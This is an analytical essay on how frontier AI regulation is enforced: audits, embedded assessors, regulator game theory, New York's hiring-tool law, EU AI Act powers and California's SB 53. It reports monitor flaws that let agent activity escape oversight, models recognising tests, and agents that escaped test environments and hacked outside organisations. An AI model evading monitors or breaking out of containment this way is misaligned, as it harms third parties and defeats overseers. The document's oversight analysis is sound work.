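Two auditors can both report that a developer complied after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At AAL-2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

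The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The Illinois statute doesn't set an AAL, and according to the paper, no auditor can yet assure the state that a developer hasn't deceived it.

Brundage and colleagues also want developers to disclose their financial ties with auditors. They call for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. A non-profit body would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The non-profit body could do what the second team did in Gujarat if it repeats some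 of the auditors' work as well as reading their reports.

The proposal depends on competent auditors, who are very scarce. Some of its authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate frontier models and could gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason for some caution about the recommendations, though the same people also know best what current evaluations miss. The paper warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and it recommends that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. An annual audit like the one in Illinois could easily describe a model that the developer has since replaced.

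### Assessors inside the company

Assessors could keep up with these changes by working at the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. Nuclear power and banking already use on-site inspection.

METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The assessor found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from somewhere else, which made the system much less likely to monitor it. Because of another bug, the system did not monitor subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. An outsider testing the released model would have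 had almost no chance of finding either problem.

The second assessment, by METR and Redwood Research, followed the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The assessors planned two days on site but spent six, and the assessment covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They used AI agents for much of the analysis, but the agents were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

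The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting assessors. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control, except that the developer could remove sensitive information. Working continuously would leave few of the unaudited periods that the simulated company exploited. Charnock and colleagues also discuss options for companies without a permanent team, including unannounced checks by assessors.

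Developers' most obvious objection is the risk to their secrets. An assessor in the building may overhear plans that have nothing to do with safety, and could later work for a competitor. The paper suggests supervised access, company-owned computers and waiting periods before assessors can join a rival. These precautions are reasonable, but a company that decides which rooms an assessor may enter can also keep the assessor away from a problem. The paper therefore proposes that developers give a specific reason whenever they refuse a request for information.

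Legal risk is a harder problem, because an assessor's notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. A US court, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While the arrangement is voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing to let assessors in. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. These might persuade nervous companies to take part, but they would also let them suppress the worst findings, the ones a regulator most needs to see.

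Assessors may also lose some of their independence if they rely on the company's goodwill for access and work beside its staff every day. American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised, and AI assessors could face a similar rule. Friendship and the hope of being invited back are harder to regulate. Rotating assessors would help, but newcomers need time to learn the company's systems, and METR called a flaw it found in Anthropic's monitoring "highly non-obvious" without such knowledge.

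A voluntary assessor has no duty to tell the regulator about a breach. Under the proposal, serious concerns go first to a senior employee, then to the board or a similar body, and should reach the government only if neither acts. This gives the company a chance to fix problems quickly, but the regulator may hear of a breach months after the assessor does. A law could instead require assessors to report suspected violations directly, though staff might then be less willing to talk to them.

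The shortage of experts limits all of these plans. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators may have to move staff from research and pre-release testing. From 2028, Illinois's annual audits will need many of the same people, and a state agency that wanted its own inspectors would have to compete with developers' salaries.

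## When a regulator's threat to enforce is credible

A developer that breaks the rules pays no penalty unless a regulator acts on the evidence. The threat to enforce is credible only if the regulator would still want to act after a violation, and it may have good reasons not to. Suppose an investigation and trial would cost a state $3 million, with an even chance of winning California's maximum penalty of $1 million. The state would expect to recover $500,000. States rarely bring such cases to recover money, but this one would still take $3 million and staff away from other work.

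To show that a developer's safety test was inadequate, the agency also needs experts who could have designed a better one. Losing in court may be worse than never suing, because a narrow ruling on what counts as a misleading statement would weaken every later threat. A case may also offend an industry that pays a lot of tax, or a foreign government that can retaliate. Developers know all this, so they can lower their estimate of *q*, the chance of punishment for complying only with the letter of the requirements.

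### A game with three players

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models the regulator as a player with interests of its own. Each round of the game involves one member from each of three populations: users, developers and regulators. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system, developers choose whether to build it safely, and regulators choose whether to enforce the rules.

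The table gives the payoffs when the user adopts, using the paper's figures for low enforcement costs. A sale is worth 4 to the developer, safety costs it 0.5, and punishment costs it 1.5. The regulator receives 4 in funding whenever a user adopts. Enforcing costs it 0.5, and punishing a developer costs another 0.5. The last column shows what changes if users check the regulator's record first and don't adopt when the regulator is lax.

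| Developer | Regulator | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff | Regulator's payoff if users check its record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does nothing | 3.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 2.5 | 3, plus any reward | 3, plus any reward |
| Unsafe | Does nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A user gets a payoff of 4 from a safe system and less from an unsafe one, possibly a loss. If the user doesn't use the system, nobody earns anything, but a safe developer and an enforcing regulator still bear their costs.

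Without a reward, and with users who don't check, the regulator earns 4 by doing nothing and at most 3.5 by enforcing. Raising the punishment for developers doesn't help, because a regulator that never enforces never imposes it.

Nobody in the game works out a best strategy. Players copy each other instead. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with that of a random member of its own population and copies that member with probability

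1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)),

where *d* is how much more the other player earns and β is how strongly players respond to the difference. The paper sets β at 0.1, so a player copies someone who earns 1.5 more about 54% of the time and someone who earns 1.5 less about 46% of the time. Players also switch at random now and then. Successful strategies therefore spread slowly and with many reversals. In the basic game, idle regulators take over and developers stop paying for safety. Users put up with unsafe AI if they still gain something from it and abandon it if they don't.

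Alalawi and colleagues find two conditions under which some safe development survives. One is that the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers, provided that unsafe AI still leaves users better off than no AI. If the reward is 2, regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers do better by building safely when more than a third of regulators enforce. This can create an endless cycle in which regulators enforce, developers become safe, regulators find nobody to catch and stop looking, and developers become unsafe again.

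If all users adopt, the equations imply that over this cycle an average of two-thirds of developers are safe and one-third of regulators enforce. Doubling the developers' punishment halves the share of regulators that enforce but doesn't change the average share of safe developers, because regulators enforce less once the heavier punishment starts to work. Halving the cost of enforcement raises the share of safe developers to five-sixths. In this model, a legislature would do better to spend money on inspectors than to threaten larger fines.

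The other condition is that users check the regulator's record and enforcement costs little. An idle regulator then earns 0 and an enforcing one earns 3.5 even when every developer is safe, so regulators have no reason to stop enforcing. But when the researchers raised the cost of enforcement from 0.5 to 5, it exceeded the 4 in funding that adoption brings, and users' checks were no longer enough to secure safe development.

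*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result in a game where users deal with a developer repeatedly and pay to check on it. The paper treats regulation as a fixed punishment, so the regulator makes no choices. AI becomes both safe and widely used when the punishment exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally.

For frontier AI, the condition about users is the harder one to meet. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot has little reason to investigate how well the European Commission enforces testing for bioweapons risks, because the danger falls mostly on other people. Rewards for enforcement are easier to imagine, since an elected state attorney general can expect credit for a famous case. But this reward favours action after a public disaster over routine inspections that might prevent one.

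### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues gave language models the same payoffs and asked them to play the user, the developer and the regulator. In each game, all three players were copies of the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large.

GPT-4o and Mistral Large often behaved differently. In single-round games, letting users respond to the regulator's reputation made GPT-4o's players more trusting and more compliant, even when enforcement was expensive. It had the opposite effect on Mistral Large's players. Users avoided the AI systems, developers built unsafe ones and regulators did nothing. In ten-round games, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while Mistral Large's players became less cooperative at first and then recovered. When players were assigned personalities,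 such as a strict regulator or an aggressive developer, games with either model usually ended with no trust, safety or enforcement.

Buscemi and colleagues warn that the choice of model strongly affects the results, and suggest that the players may be mixing the payoffs with attitudes absorbed from their training data. Neither version of the game is evidence about real companies, because the researchers chose the payoffs and nobody observed an actual developer or regulator. Real regulators also don't come in large populations that copy whoever earns more. The mathematical version still usefully shows that a credible threat needs a regulator with a reason to act, but the language-model version adds little to that.

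### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of weak enforcement. Since July 2023, it has required employers that screen job candidates with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

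For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each site. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had published both.

The 95% of employers that posted no audit may not all have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may be breaking the law. The study calls this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those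 that don't. When the researchers asked employers directly, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law didn't apply to them.

Some employers also appear to have hidden bad results. The published audits contained 386 impact ratios, which compare how often a tool favours one group with how often it favours another. Only nine were below 0.8, the level below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias, but a bad ratio could help a rejected candidate win a discrimination lawsuit. At $1,500 a day, the fines for not publishing come to at most $547,500 a year, which may well be less than such a lawsuit would cost.

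Even that fine was unlikely, because the city mostly waited for complaints. In September 2024, more than a year after the law took effect, the responsible agency told Columbia News Service that it had received none. Rejected applicants rarely know that software rejected them, and the city's hotline also made it hard to complain. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the law's first two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

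The agency had also examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Employers' discretion over whether the law covers them can't explain much of this difference, because all 32 had published audits. The agency missed problems in documents it had reviewed. It had a formal procedure for such reviews and an arrangement to consult the city's technology office, but according to the Comptroller it used neither when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

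The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. Even its powers are in dispute. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the agency no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that it may. (Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

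A change of leadership can make the same agency much more threatening. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the city's new mayor planned to add 71 posts to the agency's staff of 450. In September 2026, the agency announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, with an initial budget of $4 million. The same month, it reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash. The settlement concerned delivery workers' pay rather than hiring software, but employers that ignored Local Law 144 in 2024 probably have more reason to comply now.

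### Pressure on frontier regulators

Most frontier AI laws use numerical thresholds, so companies have less room to argue about whether they are covered. Null compliance can still arise with incident reports. If a developer files none in a year, California can't tell whether the developer had no incidents or just didn't report them. A regulator that assumes there were none would repeat New York City's mistake.

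A regulator needs technical staff to check what is behind a developer's silence. When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for about 140 people, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Much of the office's work, such as promoting AI in Europe, has nothing to do with supervising frontier models. A single large developer can easily assign more engineers to a model than the whole office employs. American states have even fewer resources for this work, since an attorney general's office handles everything from price-fixing to consumer fraud. New York's new office at least has dedicated funding from fees that large developers pay.

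Public bodies also have to compete with developers for computing hardware. Alalawi and colleagues therefore recommend that governments invest in their own capacity to assess large AI systems and subsidise outside organisations that make regulation more effective.

The Commission also faces pressure from the US government. In September 2025, it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. In December, it fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that act, from entering the country. Both fines went ahead, so American objections are not a veto, but they do add the risk of tariffs on European carmakers and other exporters that have nothing to do with AI. A fine under the AI Act would probably meet the same response,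 since most of the companies that could be fined are American.

American states have to consider whether their laws will survive, because the US Constitution lets Congress override state law (pre-emption). Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) describes two attempts to do so. In March 2026, the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which became public in June, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models.

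A proposal for Congress to override state AI laws can weaken those laws even if it never passes. If a developer sees a 10% chance of punishment under a state law, and a 30% chance that Congress will override the law before the case ends, the chance of punishment falls to 7%. The possibility of an override also discourages agencies from hiring specialists to enforce a law that may not last. General laws are safer because the White House framework would let states keep their powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers. An attorney general who expects pre-emption therefore has a reason to rely on those powers instead of a frontier AI statute.

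California has a problem because it would be policing companies that support its budget. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, the money helped turn a multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus. This dependence didn't stop the state from suing OpenAI in November after a notorious incident. It might matter more in a less publicized case, such as a skipped safety test that harmed nobody, where the Attorney General would gain little public credit and a company could still threaten to move.

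### Starting with cooperation

A regulator with few staff can't take every company to court. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed arranging sanctions in a pyramid, with persuasion at the bottom, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up only if a company refuses to cooperate, and moves back down if it starts cooperating. Persuasion should settle most cases, because companies know that refusing to cooperate would lead to heavier sanctions.

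Persuasion saves an agency's enforcement resources, which makes its remaining threats more credible. Suppose an agency can bring one case a year against five developers. If all five comply only with the letter of the rules, each has a 20% chance of being the target. If the agency wins over four of them through persuasion, the fifth is almost certain to be the target, with no change in the agency's budget.

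Regulators of frontier AI also need information that only developers have. An engineer is more likely to explain a weakness in a safety test to an official who wants to fix it than to one who is collecting evidence for a trial. If the regulator treats a well-meaning company as a cheat, the company may become defensive and let its lawyers decide the minimum it must do.

The lower steps of the enforcement pyramid work only if the top step is a penalty that developers fear. The European Commission can fine a developer 3% of worldwide turnover and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Penalties under California's SB 53 stop at $1 million per violation, and there is no licence to suspend, so a developer that refuses to be persuaded loses little under that law. South Korea's law provides for corrective orders before fines, but the fines are too small to worry a large company.

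The method is also slow, and it relies on the regulator noticing that a company isn't cooperating. A developer that files every document on time and answers every letter politely will look cooperative even if its tests are worthless. A regulator that starts with persuasion therefore has to do some checking from the beginning. If it learns that a model with dangerous capabilities has inadequate safeguards, it may have to skip the warning letter.

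A cooperative regulator may also end up serving the industry it supervises, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. This can happen without bribery, because officials who hear mainly from developers may come to see problems as developers do, and some will hope to work for them later. The risk is unusually high in frontier AI because the companies employ so many of the people who understand the technology.

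From outside, successful cooperation and capture look much the same, since both produce friendly meetings and few fines. An independent reviewer can help tell them apart by redoing a sample of the regulator's work, as the Comptroller did with the 32 hiring audits. If the regulator's conclusions hold up, it is probably doing its job despite being friendly. New York City's regulator was not, since it found one problem where the Comptroller found 17, although neglect and a lack of expertise were likelier causes than capture.

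Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to give public interest groups access to the regulator's information, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the right to take legal action themselves. American frontier AI laws provide little of this. Full access would be unwise where documents describe how to defeat a safeguard, but a small number of vetted outsiders could read them under the same confidentiality rules as officials. Outside groups also have their own interests, and some would rather win a public fight than see a problem fixed quietly.

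A regulator can also limit its own discretion by publishing its timetable for escalation. It might give a developer 30 days to answer a request, then issue a formal warning, and open a case after 60 days. Officials would have to explain in public why they had let a deadline pass, so they would find it harder to postpone a case indefinitely when a company has become friendly or a foreign government has complained.

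## The European Union's first use of its enforcement powers

The European Commission has some of the heaviest sanctions of any regulator that enforces frontier AI laws, but developers mostly have to guess whether it will use them. Its enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. By early December it had sent several rounds of questions but had not announced formal proceedings against any developer or fined one.

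### A year of duties without fines

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, models already on the market when the duties began are exempt from enforcement until August 2027. This exception matters less as developers replace their older models.

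During the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers explain how they handle systemic risks and the Office presses them to improve. The European Commission still calls these talks its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, calls the first year's supervision "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. During that year, the Commission had only the bottom level of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which is persuasion.

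Training data summaries give the clearest view of how companies behaved in that year. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, using the Commission's template. In March 2026, seven months after the duty began, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Of five summaries graded from other developers, four passed, including those for two open models, Hugging Face's SmolLM and Swiss AI's Apertus. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a similar account that month from an AI Office official, who said some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including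 the summary.

Small teams wrote a summary, so writing one can't be very expensive. The larger cost probably comes later, if copyright holders read the summary and sue. A company that feared lawsuits and faced no fine had good reason to publish nothing, which is the open breach of the earlier model.

The fine was only postponed, though. The Commission can punish a company that still has no summary after August 2026, so some companies may have planned to publish at the last moment. The big developers also kept publishing safety frameworks that year. The episode is therefore some evidence of how companies treat unwelcome disclosures when there is no penalty, but little evidence of whether the same companies skimped on safety tests.

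### What the Commission can do

Suppose the Commission suspects that a developer switched off a model's software tools when testing its hacking ability, which made the model look harmless.

It can start by requesting the test logs. According to an article on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' analysis, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article gives the maximum fine for ignoring a request as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives 1% or €7.5 million, but Article 101 of the Act sets the higher maximum both for ignoring a request and for breaking the safety duties. If the maximum for ignoring a request were lower, a developer with a serious breach to hide might do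 better to withhold the logs and pay the smaller fine.

If the logs are inconclusive, the European Commission can run the test itself with the tools switched on. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the inspectors' activity. Without seeing the inspectors' questions, the developer can't train the model on them, although the model might still recognise that it is being tested.

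The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work. It must consider any ties between an expert and the developer, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object in writing but neither chooses nor pays the expert, which avoids the main weakness of the old audit system in Gujarat. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It will need people to run them, and only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to the headline of Pisonero Hernández's article, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

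If the new test shows that the model is good at hacking and has weak safeguards, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can act before it opens formal proceedings and keep the model off the market while the case continues. For this, there must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and evidence that points at first sight to a breach (a prima facie finding). In the earlier example, a month's suspension would cost the developer three-quarters as much as the maximum fine, and the developer would lose that money much sooner.

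A fine takes longer because the Commission must first open proceedings, send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexed evidence. The developer can also see the documents behind the findings, though only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts. If the Commission then finds an intentional or negligent breach, it can impose a fine. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

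Developers can't easily wait for a case to expire. The Commission has five years from the breach, or from the end of a continuing breach, and every request for information restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. But the rules set no deadline for finishing a case. The Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it two years later. A frontier developer may replace the model under investigation several times in two years.

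The Commission doesn't have to use these powers in a fixed order. It can investigate without opening proceedings. If it opens proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a formal decision.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

A developer has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs the Code, but signing changes how it shows that it has met them. The Commission can check whether a signatory kept the Code's specific commitments, while a company that hasn't signed has to defend its own methods.

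Signing the Code reduces the chance that the regulator will mistake a sincere company's good safety work for a breach. It carries some risk for a company that only wants to produce paperwork, because a detailed commitment is easier to check than a broad duty to mitigate risk. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Signatories could expect closer help from the AI Office in the first year, according to a Commission notice reprinted by EUbusiness.

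The Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Outsiders can't tell whether the Commission has examined Meta or xAI more closely than the signatories, because it hasn't named those it questioned in August.

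Signing the Code didn't make companies more open about training data. OpenAI and Google signed all of it, but as of March 2026 they had published no more training data summaries than xAI had. Signing doesn't protect a company from possible proceedings either, since the two developers that now face them both signed.

### The first information requests

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler gives the date as August 24, while the article on Mondaq gives August 29. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had been sent one, so not all the requests can date from August 29. That is probably the date when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, announced them. August 29 was a Saturday, and AFP's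 *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that she posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend. The Commission confirmed the requests on September 1.

One set of questions concerned safety and security. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen later told journalists the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market. Both questions cover more than whether a document exists, but a company could still answer them by describing a weak process well, so much depends on whether the Commission next asks for the underlying records.

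The other set concerned copyright and training data. According to the article on Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had published no training summary and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. But TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as giving that figure for both subjects combined, so the number of companies without a summary may be lower.

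If the description on Mondaq is correct, a large developer that had published nothing but kept talking to the AI Office would not have received the second set. The companies that did receive it may therefore not be the ones that the researchers criticised in March. The recipients had ignored both the duty to publish and the invitation to talk, in a year when doing so carried no penalty. However, some of them may be small firms that didn't know the rules applied to them, or may sell only models released before August 2025.

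There appears to be no public count of how many companies published a summary after receiving a request. Such a count could show whether a letter backed by a possible fine gets companies to publish when a year of invitations did not. It would be easy to produce, since the summaries have to be public and the March researchers already have a method for grading them. The grades would matter as much as the count, because a rise in numbers alone could mean only that companies had started to comply formally.

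### Questions about the escaped agents

In late July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems during security tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured a simulated environment, leaving it connected to the real internet, and Claude got into the systems of three organisations using fairly simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

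The Commission later sent both companies specific questions about the incidents. Bloomberg reports that the Commission contacted them in October, but Virkkunen said on November 9 that it had sent the questions the previous Friday, November 6. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* mentions two requests to each company, which may explain the difference, and says that the Commission received their replies on November 24.

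The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen explained the questions by saying that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Some gaps in reporting may therefore be unintentional. But if a company knew of an incident and missed the deadline, the Commission would have a much simpler case than one about the quality of a risk assessment. It would need to prove when the company learned of the incident, when it reported it, and that the incident was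 serious enough to report.

Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. These requests are not the formal proceedings that can end in a fine, although some outlets, such as Punto Informatico, already call the requests an investigation.

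If the Commission does open proceedings, developers will learn that it is willing to go beyond asking questions, even though President Trump objects to EU action against American technology companies. They still won't know how it judges a risk assessment, because the replies are confidential and the Commission has not yet explained in a decision what makes an assessment adequate. Outsiders also can't tell whether the questions have made either company safer, because both already had strong reasons to tighten their tests after such embarrassing incidents.

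The likely size of a fine is just as uncertain, and the legal maximum is a poor guide to it. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms that allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. Lawfare estimates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion, so 10% would exceed €30 billion. The fines were less than 3% of that maximum. In the earlier example, where the maximum fine was $1.2 billion, the same fraction would be about $36 million. That is less than the $50 million the developer saved by skipping the safety work, so the fine wouldn't deter it even if punishment were certain. One case against Google isn't enough to predict how the Commission will treat AI developers, but a token first fine could make other developers less worried about being fined.

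Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter described in Uuk's newsletter, The Future Society and other groups asked it to follow its requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the EU needs to be able to verify what providers declare about themselves, because the strictest duties depend on those declarations. The Commission would learn more about their accuracy from an evaluation than from another questionnaire, but it has not announced an evaluation.

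### Whether the Act covers models in testing

Both companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply to what happened, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover a model still in testing, according to Punto Informatico.

A Commission official quoted there accepts part of this argument. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading is broad, because placing a model on the market normally means supplying it for others to use, and an agent that breaks into a company's servers hasn't been supplied to anyone. It would also make the Act's application to an experiment depend on the outcome.

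The Commission has some support in the Act's text, because the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A developer that meant to keep its agents in a simulation can argue that it never ran such a trial.

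Article 55 may support a stronger case. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate the risks of developing, selling and using those models. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If an escaped agent ran on one of the models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell in the EU, the argument is fairly strong. If it ran on an unreleased model, the company can reply that Article 55 covers development risks only for models that reach the market. Both companies promised in the Code to manage risks throughout a model's life, but a voluntary code can't widen the Act's scope.

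These arguments create different incentives for developers. If the Act applies only once a model has escaped, the duty begins too late for the developer to build a stronger test environment. Under the Article 55 argument, the developer would have had to consider the risk before starting the test. If neither argument succeeds, a developer could keep its most dangerous models in internal use for longer, beyond the reach of the Act. California and Illinois at least ask large developers for regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

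Timing could also make fines harder to impose. The disclosed July incidents happened when the duties already applied but before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on August 2, 2026. The companies could argue that it can't punish them for conduct that carried no fine at the time. The Commission might answer that the breach was the inadequate risk assessment rather than the incident, and that the breach continued until the company corrected the assessment. It would then need evidence of what each company's risk assessment contained after August 2, which may be one reason to ask how the companies have changed their practices since the incidents.

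## California's disclosure law and the lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, while the European Commission was still asking the company about its escaped agents. SB 53, the state's disclosure law, had been in effect for more than ten months, but both of Bonta's claims rest on older, more general laws. A state official had already told legislators that the incident behind the lawsuit fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

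### How SB 53 makes a promise enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. Suppose a developer's framework says that a person will review every alert from the system that monitors its test agents. The developer then breaks the law if it leaves alerts unread, even though no law separately requires such a review and a competitor may not promise one.

The framework also has to cover unreleased models. It must address the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Promises about internal testing are hard for outsiders to check, though, because the transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

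The table applies the statute's text, as archived in the AGORA database of AI laws, to hypothetical conduct by a large developer.

| Conduct | Penalty under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publishes a framework that leaves out a required topic | Up to $1 million |
| Skips a test that its framework promised | Up to $1 million |
| Misleads the public about how it manages catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
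| Doesn't report a critical safety incident | Up to $1 million |
| Runs a dangerous test with weak containment that its framework allows | None |
| Loses control of a model that damages another company's servers but hurts nobody | None for the loss of control itself |
| Drops a safeguard from its framework and publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | None |

The penalty amount depends on the violation's severity, but the statute doesn't specify whether a month-long breach counts as one violation or thirty. The section that creates the penalty doesn't provide for a court order, so a developer could pay without having to do the safety work it skipped.

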